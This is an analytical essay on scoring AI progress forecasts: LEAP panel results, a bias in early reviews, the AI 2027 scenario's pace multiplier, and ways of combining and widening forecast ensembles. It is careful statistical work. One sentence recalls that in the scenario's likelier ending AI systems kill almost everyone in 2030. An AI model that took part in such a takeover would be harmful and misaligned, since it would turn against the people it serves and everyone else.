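Two misses out of five would also be normal if Todd's intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do, because even a calibrated forecaster would miss half the time with such intervals. The size of the misses is better evidence of a problem, especially on LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. Two of his three successes are provisional because the horizon and revenue questions don't settle until the end of December. His median of $225 billion for frontier AI companies' revenue could still prove too high.

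Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast about halfway between that trend and the old one, and progress stayed on the faster one. The midpoint can be a sensible median, but the forecast also needs a range wide enough to cover both trends. In the horizon example, doubling every 196 days from 1.5 hours gives 3.7 hours at the end of 2026, and doubling every 89 days gives 10.9 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 6.4 hours, and a range of 5 to 9 hours misses both results.

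He also says he had underrated small gains on low scores, since going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds the two gains are 0.7 and 0.8, so he is about right for low scores. Doubling a higher score is a larger step, and going from 45% to 90% is a gain of 2.4.

Todd is probably too hard on himself about his forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027, and AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which takes at least two years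 from publication. A proof from September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland had found this rule before making his forecast, and he gave a 2% chance.

### Why early reviews lean towards "underestimated"

We can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as the benchmark record passes it, but we can tell that one was too high only at the deadline, because the record might still reach it before then. Anyone who reviews forecasts early will therefore find more that were too low than too high, even if the forecasters had no bias.

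Suppose ten forecasters each predict that a different benchmark record will rise by 10 points in a year. The actual gains are 0, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 20 points, so five forecasts are too high and five too low, by matching amounts. A record that gains G points a year at a steady pace reaches its forecast after 120/G months. The five faster records reach theirs after 10.9, 10, 8.6, 7.5 and 6 months.

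| End of month | Known to be reached or beaten | Known to be too high | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A reviewer who looked only at the settled forecasts after nine months would find that progress had beaten all three. This bias would remain even if each record made its whole gain in a single jump on a random date. In that case, records would have beaten about four of the ten forecasts by the nine-month mark, and none could yet be called too high.

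One remedy is to count the open forecasts as well. In this example, unbiased forecasters would have three out of ten forecasts overtaken after nine months, while seven out of ten would be a sign of bias. Another remedy is to collect forecasts for several dates, as LEAP does, and judge only those that have come due.

Two of the panel's forecasts came due at the end of 2025, and both were too low. The FrontierMath record was 40.7%, compared with the experts' forecast of 31%, and Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work when most members had expected 4%. Two results are a small sample, but this bias doesn't affect them. The early overtakings also seem to have come too early for the bias to explain. In the example, no record reaches its forecast before half the time has passed, but if the scores on the corrected problems count, the FrontierMath record passed the experts' 2030 median with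 about four fifths of the time left.

Some of the panel's open forecasts may still prove too high. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. That requires the share to nearly triple every year. Mayland assumed it would double each year, which gives 2.2%, and the superforecasters' median was 2%. The outcome won't be known until 2027 is over. In the 2022 tournament, too, forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology.

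A forecast of when something will happen can be proved too late at any time before the forecast date, but it can't be proved too early until that date has passed. That takes six months for a six-month forecast and decades for a forecast of 2050. So in any review made now, the forecasts known to be too early will mostly be short-range ones, such as those company leaders like to make, and any long-range forecasts known to be wrong will be too late. This accounts for some of the contrast Todd found between company leaders and everyone else.

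### What the AGI dates mean

In the spring 2026 survey, members also forecast artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes a different test, beating the best humans at the vast majority of such tasks.)

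Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, their median years for its arrival were 2050 and 2047, respectively. The median expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, and it reaches 50% nearer 2057.

The median expert's 25th percentile was 2039 and the 75th was 2065. These dates describe a typical member's uncertainty, not how much members disagree. A median of 2050 could also come from a panel split evenly between members confident of 2035 and members confident of 2065, who would disagree strongly but each have little uncertainty.

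To combine the two, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each member's percentiles and pool them. The variance of the pooled distribution is

total variance = average variance within members + variance of the members' means

Across all the questions in the first three surveys for which members gave ranges, members' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement among them 51%. If the AGI forecasts split the same way, the pooled distribution would be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's. Its middle half would span roughly 37 years instead of 26, so 2039 to 2065 would be too narrow to represent the range of expert opinion.

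The AGI question also mixes a forecast of technology with a forecast of what panel members will say about it. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a similar question in its first survey, which asked members to estimate what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a member could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the error. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but AGI could still arrive years before most members agree that it has.

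### Whether the panel changed its mind

Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of view from noise. The institute made its first such comparison in spring 2026, when it repeated a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Members answered on a scale from 5 (a successful product in its category) to 10 (an event as important as the rise of humans).

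| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

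This is a modest upward revision, and members may have made it for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks they had misjudged. There is less sign of learning in their near-term forecasts. By the time of the spring survey, FrontierMath scores had passed the experts' median forecast for 2025, and GPT-5.2 had matched their 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, but their median time-horizon forecast still implied roughly the old seven-month doubling time.

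## AI 2027: grading a scenario by its pace

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a story about how AI could surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. It contains many figures that readers can check, but most are single values, without the percentiles that LEAP asks its panel for. The authors grade the story by estimating how fast real events are progressing compared with its timeline.

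### One path among many

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. By early 2026, AI speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50%. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The scenario has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

AI 2027 bases its figures up to the end of 2026 mostly on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI has a growing effect on the speed of AI research, and AI 2027 describes its guesses as much less certain. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

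In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They didn't simply pick the likeliest event at every step, because that leaves out too many surprises. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. The likeliest course for any month is that nothing happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

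1 − 0.97³³ = 63%

The single most likely path is therefore unusually smooth. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events. If most of these would delay AI, as a war or strict regulation might, leaving them out also makes the scenario's dates too early.

### Mode, median and mean

The AI 2027 team chose 2027 because it was the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode and partly because changing the scenario would have been annoying.

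The mode comes before the median when a distribution has a long late tail, as date forecasts usually do. A milestone can't arrive before today, but it can arrive decades late. A common choice for such dates is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve of width σ. If the median wait is m, then

mode = m × e^(−σ²) and mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

In an invented example, the wait from April 2025 follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.5 years and a σ of 0.6. The mode falls in September 2027, the median around the start of October 2028 and the mean in June 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 34%. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 while putting the odds at about two to one that reality would be slower.

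The mean is the least useful of the three, because it depends heavily on the far end of the tail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it arrives by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The last tenth of that distribution lies at least 44 years away, so the mean can't be earlier than about September 2032. If he thinks there is any chance that it never arrives, the mean is infinite.

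### The pace multiplier

For each prediction, the authors estimate

pace = (time the scenario takes to reach the observed value) / (time that has really passed)

Both times are measured from April 2025. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario.

AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, but the record was 74.5% in August, which the grading uses as the end of that period. The grading starts from 72%. If the scenario's record rises in a straight line, it gains 13 points in five months and passes 74.5% after about one month. The pace is therefore about 1/5, or 0.19 before rounding.

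That figure depends heavily on the starting value. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdko put the record at publication at around 64%. From there, the scenario's line would rise 21 points, and 74.5% would be halfway, for a pace of 0.5. The 72% may be OpenAI's inflated figure for o3, which also misled some respondents to the AI Digest survey.

For revenue, the authors predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 and $35 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. If revenue grows exponentially between the two predictions, the scenario reaches $20 billion after another

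12 × ln(20/18) / ln(35/18) = 1.9 months

Reality had taken nine months to cover 10.9 months of the story, a pace of 1.2. (This treats the $35 billion as a rate at the end of 2026. If it is the total for the year, the scenario's revenue grows faster and the pace is closer to 1.)

OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly, from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario reaches that level in June, so the valuation grew at about 0.4 times the predicted speed. The average for the two quantities is 0.8, though neither moved at that pace. One of the authors cites the same figure, 80%, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

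Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, above the scenario's figure for the whole year.

### From 65% to 90%, depending on the average

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, estimated that in 2025 the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. The August 2026 update gave 70% to 90%.

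The February result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging within each category of prediction first, and then across categories, gives the reported range of 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule.

In a simplified calculation, if the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 53%, the overall mean would be 62%.

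The authors prefer categories because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure capability directly. That is a sensible reason, but publishing the weights along with the scenario would have removed any doubt about whether the results had influenced them. The choice matters for the dates, because the authors convert the pace into a forecast by stretching the rest of the story:

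new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

| Pace | Start of the scenario's 2027 | End of the scenario's 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. For the August grade, the AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, so the poor SWE-bench Verified result no longer counted. This makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

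A single measure's grade can depend on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on AI 2027's original graph, which contained an error.

### Error in time and error in score

A forecast can be nearly right about a score and badly wrong about the date, or the reverse. Suppose a benchmark score follows an S-curve, with its log-odds rising by 1 a month, roughly the pace of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Suppose also that the forecaster predicts the right curve but shifts it in time.

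| Actual date | Shift | Actual score | Forecast | Error in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months before 50% | 12 months late | 1.8% | almost 0% | 1.8 points |
| Half a month after 50% | 1 month late | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 4 months after 50% | 12 months early | 98.2% | almost 100% | 1.8 points |

A forecast that is off by a year misses the score by less than two points on either plateau, while one that is a month late on the steep part misses by 24 points. Someone who judged only the scores would rank the forecasts in the first and last rows far above the middle one, which has by far the best timing.

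The MATH contest is a real example. The Hypermind crowd's medians imply that the record would reach Minerva's score around the end of May 2025, almost three years after it did. Progress since the contest opened had been more than four times as fast as the crowd expected. If Minerva had been published a day later, the crowd's large error in score would have become a small one in the other direction, but the error in time would have changed by only a day.

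Errors in time are therefore more stable around a jump than on a plateau, where a small error in the measured score can move the estimated date a long way. On the curve above, a score of 0.1% instead of 1.8% moves it by almost three months. Reporting the errors in both time and score is useful, especially since a company preparing for a new capability may care more about the date than about the score on a particular day.

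### When the pace measure breaks down

If a quantity hasn't changed since the scenario began, its pace is zero, and stretching the timeline to match puts every later event infinitely far away. If it has fallen below its starting value, its pace is negative, which makes no sense as a speed. The authors had the first problem with public concern about AI. Their chosen survey showed no progress, which made this their biggest error, although they think people do pay more attention to AI than a year earlier and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. A single zero also distorts an average, since four quantities on schedule and one that hasn't changed give an average pace of 80%.

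A wrong starting value can make real progress look like a standstill. The AI Futures Project set its early 2025 value for uplift, or how much AI speeds up research on AI software, too high because METR's study of AI's effect on programmers hadn't come out yet. By the end of 2025, the group explains, its estimate of uplift was about where it had originally thought uplift was at the start of the year, which resulted in a pace of 17%.

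An invented example shows how. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, while true uplift rises from 1.0 to 1.25. The scenario covers 0.3 and reality covers 0.25, which is 83% as much. But the pace measure compares the final 1.25 with the scenario's starting value of 1.2 and gives

(1.25 − 1.2) / (1.5 − 1.2) = 17%

Actual progress is behind the scenario in this example, but most of the gap existed on the first day. A forecaster who multiplied the scenario's remaining timeline by 1/0.17 would mistake an initial measurement error for slow progress.

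### Reasons for the method, and objections

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the method as writing down a concrete path, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusting the rest of the path to match the observed speed. They use it alongside their mathematical models. The method puts dollars, hours and percentage points on a common scale, and it credits forecasters who foresaw the right developments but got the speed wrong.

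Grading by pace works only if events stay roughly on the scenario's path, which is a matter of judgment. In February the authors considered most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, though the leading American companies were within two months of each other and the scenario had one of them ahead by three to nine months. The predictions in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", did worse. As far as the authors knew, the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies' security was weaker than in the story. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

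Critics can reasonably object to the choice of measures. One reader of the February post doubted that scores on coding tasks reveal much about software engineering, and Naam's comparison with company data raises the same concern. Another pointed out that nobody can grade the story's claims about alignment (whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended) as they can grade revenue. The overall pace of 75% therefore applies only to the parts of the story that are easy to count.

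The authors also grade their own work, and for uplift they have to estimate the outcome as well as the prediction. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, after considering a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. A grader could justify very different results from that evidence, but there is little sign that the authors favoured themselves. They published their spreadsheet, and *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review on LessWrong, graded the scenario more favourably than they did. It judged in early October 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario, having covered five months of it in six, which is a pace of 83%.

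More basically, a pace of 65% can't show whether the authors were overconfident, because they didn't say how likely they thought such a pace was. The lognormal example shows the kind of forecast they could have stated. A forecaster with that distribution who set the story at the mode would have a median pace of 70% for the milestone, with an 80% interval from 32% to 150%, so a result of 65% would be unremarkable. The authors presumably expected to be closer on the 2025 figures, which came mostly from extending trends, but only a published interval could have shown whether they were overconfident.

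### Behind schedule, then ahead

Stretching the scenario's whole timeline by a single factor assumes that the pace will stay constant. In February the authors doubted this because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. They therefore moved their stretched dates later by another half year or more. In November the evidence suggested that the pace was rising instead.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They start from METR's findings at Anthropic, where progress was 1.9 times as fast and about 80% of the increase was due to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. By their reckoning, the scenario doesn't reach that level until five months later. Reality had therefore covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's.

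Even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. All the authors now think an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

This revision relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR's interval for the speed-up allows an AI contribution from 1.4 to 2.4, even if the 80% share is exactly right. The estimate also covers only one company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat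 below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

The November figure doesn't replace the August grade of 70% to 90%, because it covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research, while the August grade averages quantities such as revenue and uplift. That speedup matters more than any other part of the scenario for what happens in 2027, but it also had the least reliable data in the grading of 2025.

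## Combining models and setting the spread

A forecaster who can't tell which trend will last can combine rival models of progress into a single distribution, called an ensemble. The result depends on how the forecaster averages their forecasts, how much weight each forecast gets, and how wide each one is.

### Six routes to one score

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast a benchmark's record score. Each route starts from either a model's release date or the computation that went into training it. Two routes fit an S-curve directly from that input to the score. The other four first predict the model's general ability and then convert ability into a score:

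ability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

One measure of ability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested each route on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting it to earlier models and forecasting later ones. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

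| Route to the score | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Substituting the first equation into the second gives another S-curve in the input, so the indirect routes can't produce a new shape of progress. Their advantage is that they use more data, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to record-setting models but the S-curve to all models. The ranking may be partly due to luck, since few models set records and some test windows lasted only two months.

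For their real forecasts, they used the route from release date through Elo because almost every public frontier model has an Elo rating. They made one forecast for models in a simple agent set-up and another for the best published set-ups.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Record, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
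| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.13 |

The forecast with the best setup was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, though it assumed nobody would try hard to get the most out of the models.

Pimpale and colleagues expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, and it did in April. They expected the top score on RE-Bench to reach 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, but the best score had passed 1 by the end of 2025. Their 95% interval for the RE-Bench date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use to a planner.

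They had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. All six routes had this weakness, so averaging them wouldn't have removed it.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Suppose one forecaster expects a stall and predicts a benchmark record of 40% next year, while another expects a breakthrough and predicts 80%. Each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

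Suppose two forecasters predict a score with normal distributions centred on 40% and 80%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging the probabilities they give to each range of scores produces a distribution with peaks at 40% and 80%, and only a 2.3% chance of a score between 50% and 70%. Averaging their quantiles (the two 10th percentiles, the two medians and so on) produces a single normal curve centred on 60%, with the same standard deviation. This curve gives a 95% chance to a score between 50% and 70%, which both forecasters thought very unlikely.

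*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. In the paper's tests on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, quantile averaging was still more accurate, whether the distribution from averaging probabilities was too narrow or too wide.

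Averaging probability forecasts can leave too much uncertainty because it ignores how separate pieces of evidence add up. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 80%. Each has multiplied the odds by 4, so together the evidence multiplies them by 16, and the probability should be 94%. The average is still 80%, and the same loss of information makes averaged distributions too wide. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* adds that this excess width grows as the forecasts' means move apart, and proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts.

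But this extra width helps if the members are too narrow, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles on 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for quantities with known answers. Only 26% of the experts passed a statistical test of calibration. The averaged probabilities passed in 47 of the 49 studies, and the averaged quantiles in 21. Most studies had fewer than 15 test questions, so a pass only means the test found no clear fault.

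The two sets of evidence may differ because economic forecasters work from the same published figures and rarely disagree as much as Cooke's experts did. If forecasts differ mainly because each is a noisy estimate of the same thing, averaging quantiles makes sense. It is better to average probabilities when the forecasts rest on rival theories, such as a stall and continued exponential growth, and the middle value would be wrong under either.

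### The variance rule and shared errors

For averaged probabilities, the width follows from the rule that Murphy and colleagues used to pool the LEAP forecasts. If member i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the weighted mean is μ, then

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The second sum measures the disagreement between members. In the example of the stall and the breakthrough, the rule gives a variance of 25 + 400 = 425, or a standard deviation of 20.6 points. Averaging the quantiles leaves out the second sum. Cooke shows that the width of averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the members are.

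The second term measures disagreement well, but it can badly understate how wrong the members might all be. Suppose that n members have errors with variance s², and that any two of those errors have correlation ρ. On average,

variance between members = s²(1 − ρ)

squared error of their average = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of four ensemble members each have a standard deviation of s and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the members' forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.45s around their average. The error of that average has a standard deviation of about 0.92s, roughly twice as large.

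Models fitted to the same data tend to have highly correlated errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Moore's law extends the cost trend over time, while Wright's law ties cost to total production so far. Their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

AI forecasts show some of the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was 6 points too high and the AI Digest survey's median was 7 points too high. On Cybench, they were 16 and 20 points too low, respectively. Averaging the statistical model's forecast with the median of several hundred survey responses would have given an error about as large as either one's. On RE-Bench, however, the survey's median of 1.1 was almost exactly right.

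This also weakens an argument from Sarma and colleagues. They write that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. The techniques differ, but the people behind them have all been watching the same few model releases.

A forecaster can allow for errors that the combined models share by adding a model that assumes something different, such as a stall in progress, and by making each model's spread wide enough to cover those errors.

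### A worked ensemble

METR's three doubling times from January 2026 can serve as members of an ensemble. All start from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 320 minutes on 24 November 2025, and there are 402 days from then to the end of 2026. The horizon in hours is then

(320/60) × 2^(402/doubling time)

which comes to about 22, 45 and 124 hours. The fourth member is a stall, in which the horizon doubles once more and then stops at about 11 hours.

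Working in doublings is easiest because each member can then be a normal curve. The trend members get a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, which puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.7 of the median. The stall member gets 0.5 doublings. These widths are judgments, meant to cover measurement error and changes of pace within each account.

| Member | Weight | Median, in doublings | Median, in hours | Standard deviation, in doublings |
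|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 1.00 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 196.5 days | 30% | 2.05 | 22 | 0.8 |
| 130.8 days | 30% | 3.07 | 45 | 0.8 |
| 88.6 days | 30% | 4.54 | 124 | 0.8 |

Averaging the probabilities gives the chance of a result below any number of doublings x:

F(x) = Σ wᵢΦ((x − μᵢ)/σᵢ)

The median, the x at which F equals 0.5, is 2.95 doublings, or 41 hours. Solving for x at F = 0.1 and F = 0.9 gives an 80% interval of 12 to 160 hours.

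A horizon of 100 hours is 4.23 doublings above the start. The fast member gives a result above that a 65% chance, the middle one 7% and the slow one 0.3%, so the ensemble's probability is

0.3 × 0.650 + 0.3 × 0.074 + 0.3 × 0.003 = 22%

Nearly nine tenths of that probability comes from the fast member. Anyone who dropped it as an outlier would have almost no tail left.

By the variance rule, the variance within members is 0.60 and the variance between them is 1.38, so disagreement between members accounts for 70% of the total. Making every member 50% wider therefore changes the 80% interval only from 12–160 hours to 10–196 hours. Averaging the quantiles gives a similar median of 43 hours, but an interval of only 21–84 hours and a 5% chance of passing 100 hours. Unlike averaging probabilities, averaging quantiles also gives different results on different scales. The median becomes 58 hours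 if the forecaster averages the quantiles in hours instead of doublings.

The weights matter more than the widths.

| Weights: stall, slow, middle, fast | Median | 80% interval | Chance above 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 30, 30 | 41 hours | 12–160 hours | 22% |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 21 hours | 8–129 hours | 15% |
| 10, 60, 20, 10 | 26 hours | 10–88 hours | 8% |
| 10, 10, 20, 60 | 80 hours | 14–212 hours | 41% |

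A forecaster should publish a table like this one along with the headline figure. Two people who agree on all four members can still differ fivefold on the chance of passing 100 hours, and the table shows that they disagree only about the weights.

If METR's latest trend continues, the horizon will be about 85 hours at the end of December. That is at the 73rd percentile of the distribution in the first row, while the slow trend alone puts the chance of a result that high at less than 1%. This is only weak evidence for the ensemble, because the example's weights were chosen with hindsight. But METR's January table didn't justify giving the slow trend all the weight either.

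New data can update the weights through Bayes' rule, but slowly. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the three trends predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours, and we assume the stall member predicted 6. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. If we treat the error in that estimate as normal with a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, the fast member's weight rises only from 30% to 36%, and the stall member's falls from 10% to 7%. One release is weak evidence about which trend is right, because the trends' predictions had barely separated by then. The release would have changed the forecast mainly by raising its starting point.

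### How the error should grow

The spread should depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work this out for the costs of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average change per period and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this random walk, each shock permanently shifts the cost, so forecast errors accumulate. If the model is instead a straight line with random scatter around it, a shock this year has no effect on next year's cost. Farmer and Lafond find that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods.

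The growth of the error is easy to derive if the shocks are independent. Over the next τ periods, the future shocks add a variance of τK². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from m past changes, with a variance of K²/m, and that mistake repeats in every period. The total is

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With eight quarters of past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.1K one quarter ahead, 2.4K after a year, 4K after two years and 6.9K after four. At first the error grows with the square root of time. Once the forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty in the estimated drift dominates, and the error grows almost in proportion to time. If a forecaster with two years of data on reasoning models quotes the same margin for 2027 and 2030, the 2030 margin is far too narrow.

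The worked ensemble widens similarly. After 100 days, the slow and fast trends predict about 8 and 12 hours, a ratio of 1.5. After 402 days, the ratio is 5.6.

If METR overestimates one model's horizon, that error shifts the forecast's starting point but doesn't grow with each later model. An AI forecast therefore needs a fixed error term for measurement as well as a growing one for progress. Farmer and Lafond also cite earlier work showing that intervals based on how well a forecasting model fits past data tend to be too narrow. This is a reason to base them on backtest errors instead.

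Their data include breaks in the trend, which they didn't model separately but which affected the errors they measured. They conclude that breaks in technology costs are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. But AI benchmark scores may well be less regular than solar panel prices.

### Adding rare jumps

To allow for jumps, a forecaster can add a term Jₜ that is zero in most periods and large in a few:

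xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ + Jₜ

Suppose a capability index gains 14 points a year on average, with random shocks of 1.5 points a quarter. Suppose also that each quarter has a 5% chance of an extra jump of 8 points. The chance of at least one jump in a year is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

Jumps then contribute 1.6 points a year on average. If the 14-point average already includes past jumps, the forecaster must lower the steady drift to 12.4 points to avoid counting them twice.

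The average gain is 14 points with or without jumps. Including jumps lowers the median to about 13 points, because most years have no jump, and raises the chance of gaining at least 22 points from 0.4% to 6.5%.

The jump rate is the weak point. If jumps occur at random and a forecaster has seen two in five years, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in about 20 years to 1.4 a year. Seeing none would still be consistent with one every two years. It therefore makes sense to mix several jump rates, as the worked ensemble mixes several trends.

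A jump shifts every later forecast by the same amount, while the effect of a regime change grows each year because it alters μ. An ensemble needs models of both, since the errors of a forecaster who allows only for jumps will keep growing after a lasting change of pace.

### Checking the spread against the errors

Weather forecasters check an ensemble by comparing its spread with its errors. Over many forecasts, the average squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the average variance of the forecast distribution. They also sort the forecasts by spread, because errors should be larger on days when the spread is wider. Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts failed the first check because their spread was too narrow.

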